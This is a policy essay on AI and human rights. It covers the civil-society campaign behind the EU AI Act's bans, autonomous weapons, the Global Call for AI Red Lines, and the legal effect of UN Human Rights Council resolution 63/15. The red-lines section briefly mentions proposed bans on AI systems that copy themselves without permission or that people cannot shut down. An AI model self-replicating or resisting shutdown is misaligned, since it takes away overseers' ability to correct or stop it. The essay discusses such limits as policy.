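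### The coalition behind the AI Act's bans

More than 110 organisations signed a statement in November 2021 asking the EU to put fundamental rights first in the AI Act. EDRi, Access Now and the criminal justice group Fair Trials helped draft it, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Fair Trials had been calling for a ban on predictive policing since earlier that year.

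The coalition's most precise list dates from July 2023, when about 150 organisations signed Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023). The title refers to the closed talks in which Parliament, the member states' governments and the Commission agree on the final text of a law. The coalition wanted to ban face recognition without exceptions and all predictive policing, including programs that map places. In migration control, it asked for bans on profiling individuals with sensitive data and on forecasts that authorities use to stop people from migrating. The wording about purpose matters because a forecast of where boats will arrive can help a rescue service prepare or help border guards turn the boats back.

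The table follows these demands from Parliament's position of June 2023 to the final law.

| The coalition's demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban live face recognition in public, by anyone | Yes | Police only, with three exceptions |
| Ban face searches of recorded public footage | Yes, unless a judge allows one for a serious crime | No, but conditions apply |
| Ban all predictive policing | A broad ban covering individuals and groups | Only predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality |
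| Ban emotion recognition | At work, in education, by police and at borders | At work and in education |
| Ban profiling of migrants and forecasts used to stop them | No | No |
| No exemption for national security | Yes | No |
| Apply the same rules to exports | For prohibited systems | No |

Most of the cuts therefore came in the last stage, the talks of December 2023, but the governments had added the exemption for national security to their own position a year earlier. The demands on migration failed earliest, because not even Parliament accepted them. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* says the governments pushed hard to remove or weaken many of the prohibitions. Alexandra Geese, a Green MEP, told Computer Weekly that the weakening continued even after the last official meeting.

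The coalition also made gains in Parliament that survived the talks. The number of bans rose from four in the Commission's first draft to eight in the final Act. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, counts the limits on predictive policing, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive traits among the additions.

Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, called the outcome on live face recognition "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now answered that a ban with three exceptions is a guidebook for using the technology. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis by the coalition, went further and said the Act opens the way to legalising some uses of live face recognition for the first time in the EU. This is a fair political warning, but it overstates the law's effect, because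 each national parliament can still refuse the exceptions.

EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) recognises this opening and plans to campaign against the exceptions country by country. Hungary soon showed why that matters. In March 2025 its parliament let the police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. In response, AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* asked every EU country for a complete national ban. Attending a forbidden march is far less serious than the crimes for which the Act allows live scanning. But the police could still search recorded pictures of the march, so the coalition's failure to win a ban on such searches may be its most damaging defeat.

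The bans remain weakest on migration. The coalition concluded that none of the AI Act's bans meaningfully applies to it, and the large EU migration databases need not comply until 2030. In June 2026, more than 60 organisations began a new campaign asking the British government not to use software that guesses the age of young asylum seekers from their faces. *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation* (Collings, 2026) names Foxglove and Human Rights Watch among them. A wrong guess can put a child in accommodation for adults. The government could reply that officials already misjudge ages by eye, and a fair comparison would need error rates for both the officials and the software.

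### Companies, governments and innovation

Companies have not been united in opposing bans. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general face recognition software, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police. But that January, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued against a general ban that the European Commission was considering. Smith did not want to stop a technology that could reunite families, and said that one should treat the problem "with a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver". Campaigners reply that their proposals are already narrow, since they want to outlaw surveillance in public places and not phone locks. That is true of most of their demands for laws on use, but less true of demands to stop development, because the same model can unlock a phone and search a crowd, and improving it for one purpose improves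 it for both.

Businesses' larger complaint is that regulation drives innovation away. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Heineken, wrote that the draft AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. That December, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". EDRi answers that the bans put people's rights ahead of the private interests of the surveillance industry, which wants every technology and practice to stay available.

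The executives and Macron were mainly worried about the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which require documentation and testing. A ban on scoring citizens or monitoring pupils' emotions would hardly affect the business of making these models. For companies that sell the banned products, the innovation argument amounts to the claim that they would lose sales, which is true whenever a government bans a product as harmful. The argument deserves more weight when a ban is vague, because a company may then abandon a lawful product for fear of a fine.

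### Autonomous weapons

Stop Killer Robots at first wanted a preemptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. The coalition now asks for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and set limits on the rest. This demand is easier to defend, since a naval gun that shoots down missiles would stay legal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported the campaign's position for years. In 2019, as Hickok and colleagues recall, he called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and said international law should prohibit them. Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026. The November decision was instead to write rules by 2028, and those rules may not be binding.

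The United States set out the best-known case against a ban in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks. It argued that autonomy can save civilians, for example when a munition destroys itself after missing its target or when software detects people whom a tired soldier would overlook. The treaty that Stop Killer Robots now wants would allow many of these uses. The two sides disagree mainly about weapons that choose human targets. The campaigners reply that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that nobody may be answerable if it kills the wrong person. The second reply is more useful to a lawyer because it doesn't depend on what machines can understand. The American argument depends on the weapons being more accurate than soldiers, and there is little public evidence that they are.

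### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The campaigns above are about what people do with AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began during the General Assembly's opening week in September 2025, also covers what AI systems might do by themselves. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran it. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

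The signatories did not commit to a fixed list, but the organisers suggested examples. Some are familiar from human rights campaigns, such as mass surveillance, social scoring and autonomous weapons. Others concern dangerous capabilities, and would rule out, for example, AI systems that help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, that copy themselves without human permission, or that people cannot always shut down. Human rights law fits this second group badly because a system that can copy itself has not yet violated anyone's rights. A court would have nobody to compensate, and the case for a ban rests on what could happen later. The precautionary principle in the High Commissioner's June 2026 report is probably the closest link between the two kinds of red line.

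The American government rejected the idea within days. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The organisers point out that rival states have agreed on limits before, as in the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. Those treaties show that agreement is possible, but the nuclear treaty took years to negotiate and has inspectors who can count fuel rods, while AI has nothing as simple to count. With less than four weeks left in 2026, governments are far from an agreement. The proposal has gained one important supporter, Volker Türk, who asked for much the same thing in his September speech to the Human Rights Council.

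### How organisations received the UN resolutions

Nine civil-society groups, including Access Now, Article 19 and Privacy International, signed Derechos Digitales' *Joint statement* on the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution. They strongly commended its "refrain from or cease" wording, recalled that getting such language had been "an uphill battle", and urged states to put it into practice. They also asked states to ban particular technologies, including software that claims to detect emotions or gender, which in their view violates human rights by design.

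The nine groups also objected to the exclusion of military AI, because blanket exemptions are inconsistent with international law and many systems have both military and civilian uses. They wanted the UN's human rights bodies to pass an AI resolution as well, to complement one that was mostly about development. Resolution 63/15 came two and a half years later and is roughly what they asked for. Nobody has reported a military exclusion in it.

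Yet the reception in October 2026 was more mixed. Velez, speaking for the International Commission of Jurists, called the adoption "particularly noteworthy" and described the Council's work on new technologies that session as a concrete contribution to protecting human rights. In the joint statement that ISHR published, the organisations praised the resolution but regretted its thin treatment of AI surveillance and freedom of assembly. They also noted its acknowledgement that countries have adopted AI unevenly and that the wealth AI creates is highly concentrated. They asked the core group to look further into environmental harm.

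A resolution on human rights defenders that the Council adopted in 2025 helps explain the campaigners' regret about surveillance. The Council called on states to refrain from biometric mass surveillance, and to refrain from or cease using or transferring AI applications and spyware that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. ISHR welcomed both calls at the time. Governments had already named one of the campaigners' main targets and extended the usual formula to exports eighteen months before resolution 63/15, so campaigners could reasonably have expected the Council's first resolution on AI to say at least as much.

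In November 2026, the General Assembly's human rights committee adopted a further resolution on defenders and new technologies, led by Norway, by 167 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. According to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), it strengthens the protection of defenders against unlawful surveillance and asks for more accountability from states and technology companies. Unlike the sponsors of 63/15, Norway accepted a vote. The four governments may have opposed the text for reasons unrelated to AI, but the result suggests that sponsors who accept a vote can still win very wide support for firmer language on surveillance.

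## What legal and practical effect the call can have

The Human Rights Council cannot order a government to switch off an AI system. It is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, and under the UN Charter the Assembly itself can only recommend human rights measures to states. The Assembly's binding decisions concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget. By contrast, UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

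Resolution 63/15 binds the UN's staff, who must write the report the Council requested. A police force breaks no law by ignoring the resolution, though its conduct may violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Anyone who sued the police would therefore rely on the covenant and cite the resolution only as support.

One passage could weaken even that support. According to Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, measures to govern AI should take account of different national contexts and capacities. This is reasonable if it means a country with few engineers may need help with audits, but a government could also use it to excuse running a system it cannot check. Under the covenants, a lack of money does not excuse discrimination or arbitrary surveillance.

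### What states said at adoption

Bangladesh's mission in Geneva called the adoption "an important milestone" and described the resolution as a balanced, forward-looking approach that recognises AI's potential for development and innovation as well as its effects on rights, bdnews24.com reported. The Swiss government's summary of the session, reposted in *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026), also mentioned both risks and opportunities. Neither government presented the resolution as a prohibition.

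President Donald Trump ended American participation in the Council in February 2025, so the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, neither joined the consensus on the text nor objected to it there.

China had a seat on the Council and did not ask for a vote on resolution 63/15. The day before, the Council had adopted, also by consensus, a Chinese resolution on accessibility that showed China's own priorities. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reported that the Chinese resolution calls on states to give priority to innovation, inclusion, openness, fairness and safety in developing technologies such as AI. Egypt, one of the sponsors of 63/15, spoke in favour of it.

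China and India both dissociated themselves from the Council's 2023 resolution on digital technologies. The ATS dispatch on La Télé's site mentions no dissociation or reservation in 2026, but a short agency report could easily leave one out. The official record of the meeting should show whether any state dissociated itself. A dissociation would matter legally because a state that objects early and consistently to a new rule of customary law may not be bound by it.

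Adopting a resolution without a vote does not show that the members agreed on its wording. At the 2023 session, the Council adopted two resolutions without a vote only after members had voted down amendments to them, according to The Wire's *From China to AI*. Consensus also does not commit later governments. Alper (2024) reported in *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence* that even China co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which the United States led. Eighteen months later, a new American administration was rejecting international governance of AI.

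The number of co-sponsors is a better measure of enthusiasm, since a government has to ask to join the list. Resolution 63/15 had 13. The Council's 2025 resolution on human rights defenders and technology had more than 50, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *UN resolution to protect human-rights defenders* (2025). The comparison is rough, because some sponsors campaign for signatures and others don't, but 13 is still a small number for a resolution that nobody voted against.

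### Treaties, custom and later texts

A resolution can influence how courts read a treaty. The covenant on civil and political rights forbids "arbitrary" interference with privacy without mentioning cameras or software. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting such a word to consider its ordinary meaning, its context and the treaty's purpose, along with any later agreement or practice of the parties. Only 47 states sit on the Council, and not all of them have ratified the covenant, so a Council resolution is not an agreement of the parties. It can still help show what governments think "arbitrary" covers.

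This route has worked for face recognition. In 2018 the Council asked the High Commissioner to study new technologies and peaceful protest. The resulting 2020 report recommended a moratorium on face recognition at peaceful assemblies. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights quoted the report among the international materials in its judgment in favour of Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow metro protester. The court relied mainly on its own earlier cases, so the report probably helped without deciding the case.

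A resolution can also be evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Custom would matter most for countries that have not joined the covenant on civil and political rights, such as Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can help show that states believe the law requires a practice, depending on each resolution's content and the conditions of its adoption. Custom also requires that states actually follow the practice, and a resolution cannot substitute for that.

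Internet shutdowns show how this route can fail. In 2016 the Council condemned measures that intentionally prevent or disrupt access to information online, again without a vote on the final text. Access Now counted 75 shutdowns that year and 296 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect better counting, but states have plainly not stopped shutting down the internet.

In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a government which breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception tends to confirm the rule. By that reasoning, even internet shutdowns can support a rule against them, because governments usually justify them by citing public order or cheating in exams, and few claim a general right to shut down the internet. The reasoning is less helpful for AI because police forces that use face recognition say their systems comply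 with human rights law, which confirms only the undisputed point that unlawful systems are wrong. A useful customary rule would have to identify a specific practice to prohibit, and governments have not yet agreed on one.

The right to a healthy environment shows that a successful norm needs a basis in national law. The Council recognised the right in October 2021, and the General Assembly followed in July 2022. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated it as essential to the enjoyment of other human rights in its advisory opinion on climate change. That is fast for international law, but more than 100 countries had already put such a right into their constitutions or statutes.

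A resolution gains influence most easily when diplomats reuse its wording in later resolutions. In 2012 the Council affirmed that people's offline rights also need protection online. The General Assembly repeated this in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and in 2024 it extended the principle to the whole life cycle of AI systems. Sponsors no longer have to argue for the wording because it is so familiar.

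Copying can also go on for years without much happening outside the UN. In 2019 the Council asked its Advisory Committee for a report on new technologies. The committee recommended a systematic review of the UN's work on the subject, and the Council took up the idea in 2021, according to Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023). In 2023 the Council asked the High Commissioner's office to map that work and identify gaps, according to UN Geneva's *Le Conseil adopte cinq résolutions* (2023). In July 2024, five years after the Council requested the first report, an official presented the resulting overview of what UN bodies had already said.

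### Experts, courts and reviews

The Human Rights Committee reviews reports from states that have ratified the covenant on civil and political rights and makes recommendations to them. It applies the covenant, but it could cite resolution 63/15 to show that governments accept limits on AI. Its recommendations are not binding, but they carry more legal weight than the Council's because the treaty gives the Committee this task. In March 2024 it told the United Kingdom to end police use of face recognition at protests. The British government has not done so and is instead planning a law to regulate police use in general. A general call from the Council is unlikely to have more effect by itself than this specific recommendation under a binding treaty.

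The Council's independent experts have had more success. The Council appoints these unpaid specialists, mostly called special rapporteurs, to follow one subject or country. In 2019 Philip Alston, then the special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent a brief to the Dutch court considering the SyRI fraud-detection system. He argued that the system singled out poor neighbourhoods and threatened their residents' human rights. The court struck down the legislation behind SyRI a few months later. It might have done so without him, but he gave the judges an independent account of how such systems affect people on benefits. Another rapporteur could use the Council's new wording in a similar brief.

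National courts sometimes cite Council resolutions. In 2019 a women's college hostel in the Indian state of Kerala expelled Faheema Shirin, a student who had refused to hand in her phone every evening. She told the High Court that she needed it to study. The judge cited several Council resolutions about the internet, found that the hostel's rule violated her rights to education and privacy, and ordered the hostel to take her back. Indian courts may use international texts to interpret constitutional rights when the texts don't conflict with domestic law.

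The judge also overstated the resolutions by treating them as a finding that internet access is a fundamental freedom. The Council had said only that existing rights apply online and that states should promote access. Shirin benefited from this generous reading, but a careful appeal court might have rejected it. An Indian lawyer challenging a police camera network could try the same argument with resolution 63/15. The ATS version would probably help her more than the official wording.

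In the universal periodic review, governments also examine each UN member's human rights record about every five years. They question the member's government and make recommendations, which it may support or merely "note". They could use the Council's wording to ask, for example, which AI systems the country's police have examined and stopped using. A government that supports a recommendation makes a public promise that will be revisited at the next review.

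The review depends on governments taking part. ISHR reports that Nicaragua and the United States have persistently failed to cooperate in the current cycle, which ends in 2027, and civil-society groups want the Council to debate this. As long as the United States stays away, no government can use the review to question it directly about federal use of AI.

### Shany's assessment

In his October 2026 commentary, Shany calls the resolution "a welcome development" that "falls short in several ways". He welcomes it because it shows that states and international organisations increasingly want to specify human rights standards for AI.

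The resolution falls short of the international AI bill of human rights that Shany proposed in his 2025 white paper. That bill would set out what people can claim from whoever runs an AI system. By Shany's own summary, the Council lists existing rights that are at risk and names safeguards such as human oversight and effective remedies. If a program stops a woman's benefits, she can learn from the resolution that she ought to have a remedy, but not who must review the decision, how quickly, or what happens to her rent in the meantime.

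Defenders of the resolution can point out that general declarations sometimes lead to precise treaties, but that process can take too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The General Assembly adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and later turned most of it into two binding covenants, which took effect only in 1976, 28 years after the declaration.

If victims of dispersed harm often cannot tell that a system has harmed them, as the white paper argues, somebody else has to look for the harm, and the Council has not given anyone that job. It could do so without a treaty. In 2015 it created a special rapporteur on privacy, 15 months after the Assembly's first resolution on privacy in the digital age. A rapporteur on AI could visit countries, write to governments about particular systems and publish the replies, but could not order anyone to stop.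 The obstacle is money, and ISHR says that cuts already affect about one in four of the Council's thematic mandates.

A more demanding text would probably not have passed by consensus, as the sponsors could also answer, but they did not need consensus. Norway's resolution on human rights defenders won 167 votes in a General Assembly committee a month later. Even if some states had voted against it, a text that named two or three unlawful practices might have been more useful to courts than a vague one adopted by consensus.

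### Whether the earlier call stopped anything

The UN General Assembly used similar language in resolutions in December 2023 and March 2024, and what followed is the best evidence of the call's practical effect. There seems to be no public example of a state that stopped using an AI system because of either resolution. A ministry may have dropped a program quietly, but a government that did so because of a resolution would have had little reason to hide it.

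The closest parallel comes from the United States. On 28 March 2024, a week after the Assembly adopted the American-led resolution, the White House budget office told federal agencies to stop using AI that affects people's rights or safety by 1 December unless they had put safeguards in place, including testing and an assessment of the system's effects. Agencies could ask for extensions and waivers. The instruction was almost exactly what the Assembly had asked for, with a deadline added. However, the office had published its draft in November 2023, before the Assembly adopted either resolution, so the resolutions did not cause it. The Trump administration replaced the instruction in 2025 but kept a similar duty to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet minimum standards.

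In Italy, too, Bachelet's 2021 call can at most have helped a proposal that already existed. An Italian MP proposed suspending face recognition in public places that spring, and parliament adopted a suspension in December, three months after Bachelet's call, though it left room for police use.

But police use of face recognition expanded in Hungary and the United Kingdom, which had both joined the Assembly's consensus. Hungary extended it in 2025 to people at banned Pride marches, and London's police began to install permanent cameras.

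When authorities did give up a system, the cause was usually domestic. A court ended SyRI, and a trial with real applicants ended Amsterdam's welfare program. In both cases, judges or officials were examining a particular system and had evidence about how it worked. The Assembly named no system, set no date and asked no state to report what it had stopped using, so a government could support its call without examining any system. The Council's call will probably have the same weakness unless the Council asks states to name specific systems in its follow-up.

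### Companies

The Council addresses states, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The call can reach companies indirectly through legislation, government contracts to buy AI, and the companies' own human rights policies. The Council has encouraged all three before. For example, according to Article 19, the Council's 2025 resolution on human rights defenders contains commitments for both governments and private companies.

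Legislation has the greatest effect but takes the longest. Six years after the Council endorsed the Guiding Principles for business, France required large companies to carry out human rights due diligence. Germany followed in 2021 and the EU in 2024, so guidance from the Council can eventually become law. The EU has since exempted most of the companies it first meant to cover. Its directive also deals mainly with suppliers and product distribution, and hardly covers how customers use the products. When a company sells face recognition to a repressive police force, most of the harm comes from how the police use it.

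Companies sometimes act sooner than governments. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after staff protests and reporting by the Guardian that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft enforced its own terms of service, saying that it did not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. A UN standard can help staff and investors push for such decisions, but they first need to know what the customer is doing.

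High Commissioner Volker Türk has also approached companies directly. In his September speech, he complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Arete News reported that he planned to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce risks immediately where they could. He also wanted common limits from the governments that host these companies and from those involved in their supply chains. The request to governments is more promising, because companies can ignore a letter but need chips, data centres and export permits, all of which governments control or regulate.

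### What happens in 2027

The Council will discuss AI in June 2027, but the High Commissioner's report is not due until that autumn, about a year after the resolution. Unfortunately, governments will hold their discussion without it, though they will have the office's June 2026 report on states' obligations.

The office has delivered such work on time before. The Council requested the map of UN work on technology in July 2023, and the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR’s Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024) records that it was presented on 1 and 2 July 2024. Since then the office's finances have worsened. In June 2025 the High Commissioner told the Council that his office could not carry out some of its mandates in 2025 or 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session* (2025). Hiring limits also delayed the commission of inquiry on the eastern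 Congo. The Council requested it in February 2025, but the United Nations transcript shows that it first visited the country in July 2026. A report on AI needs a few researchers and no field mission, so a delay of some months is more likely than cancellation.

The resolution apparently does not name any uses of AI that no safeguard can make lawful, such as identifying peaceful protesters in order to punish them, but the report could. That would give judges and legislators something definite to cite. The report could also ask each government to publish a list of the systems it has examined and the ones it has stopped using. Many would refuse, but lists from 20 countries would be the first evidence that anyone follows the call.

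Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and La Télé reports that regulation will be on the agenda. Five members of the Swiss National Council, the lower house of parliament, have asked for more than non-binding declarations. Earlier summits give them little reason for optimism, since the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign even a non-binding declaration in Paris in February 2025. But the American government and the large AI companies have attended these summits, while the United States stays away from the Human Rights Council, so the summit may be the better place to ask them which uses of AI they would agree to give up.
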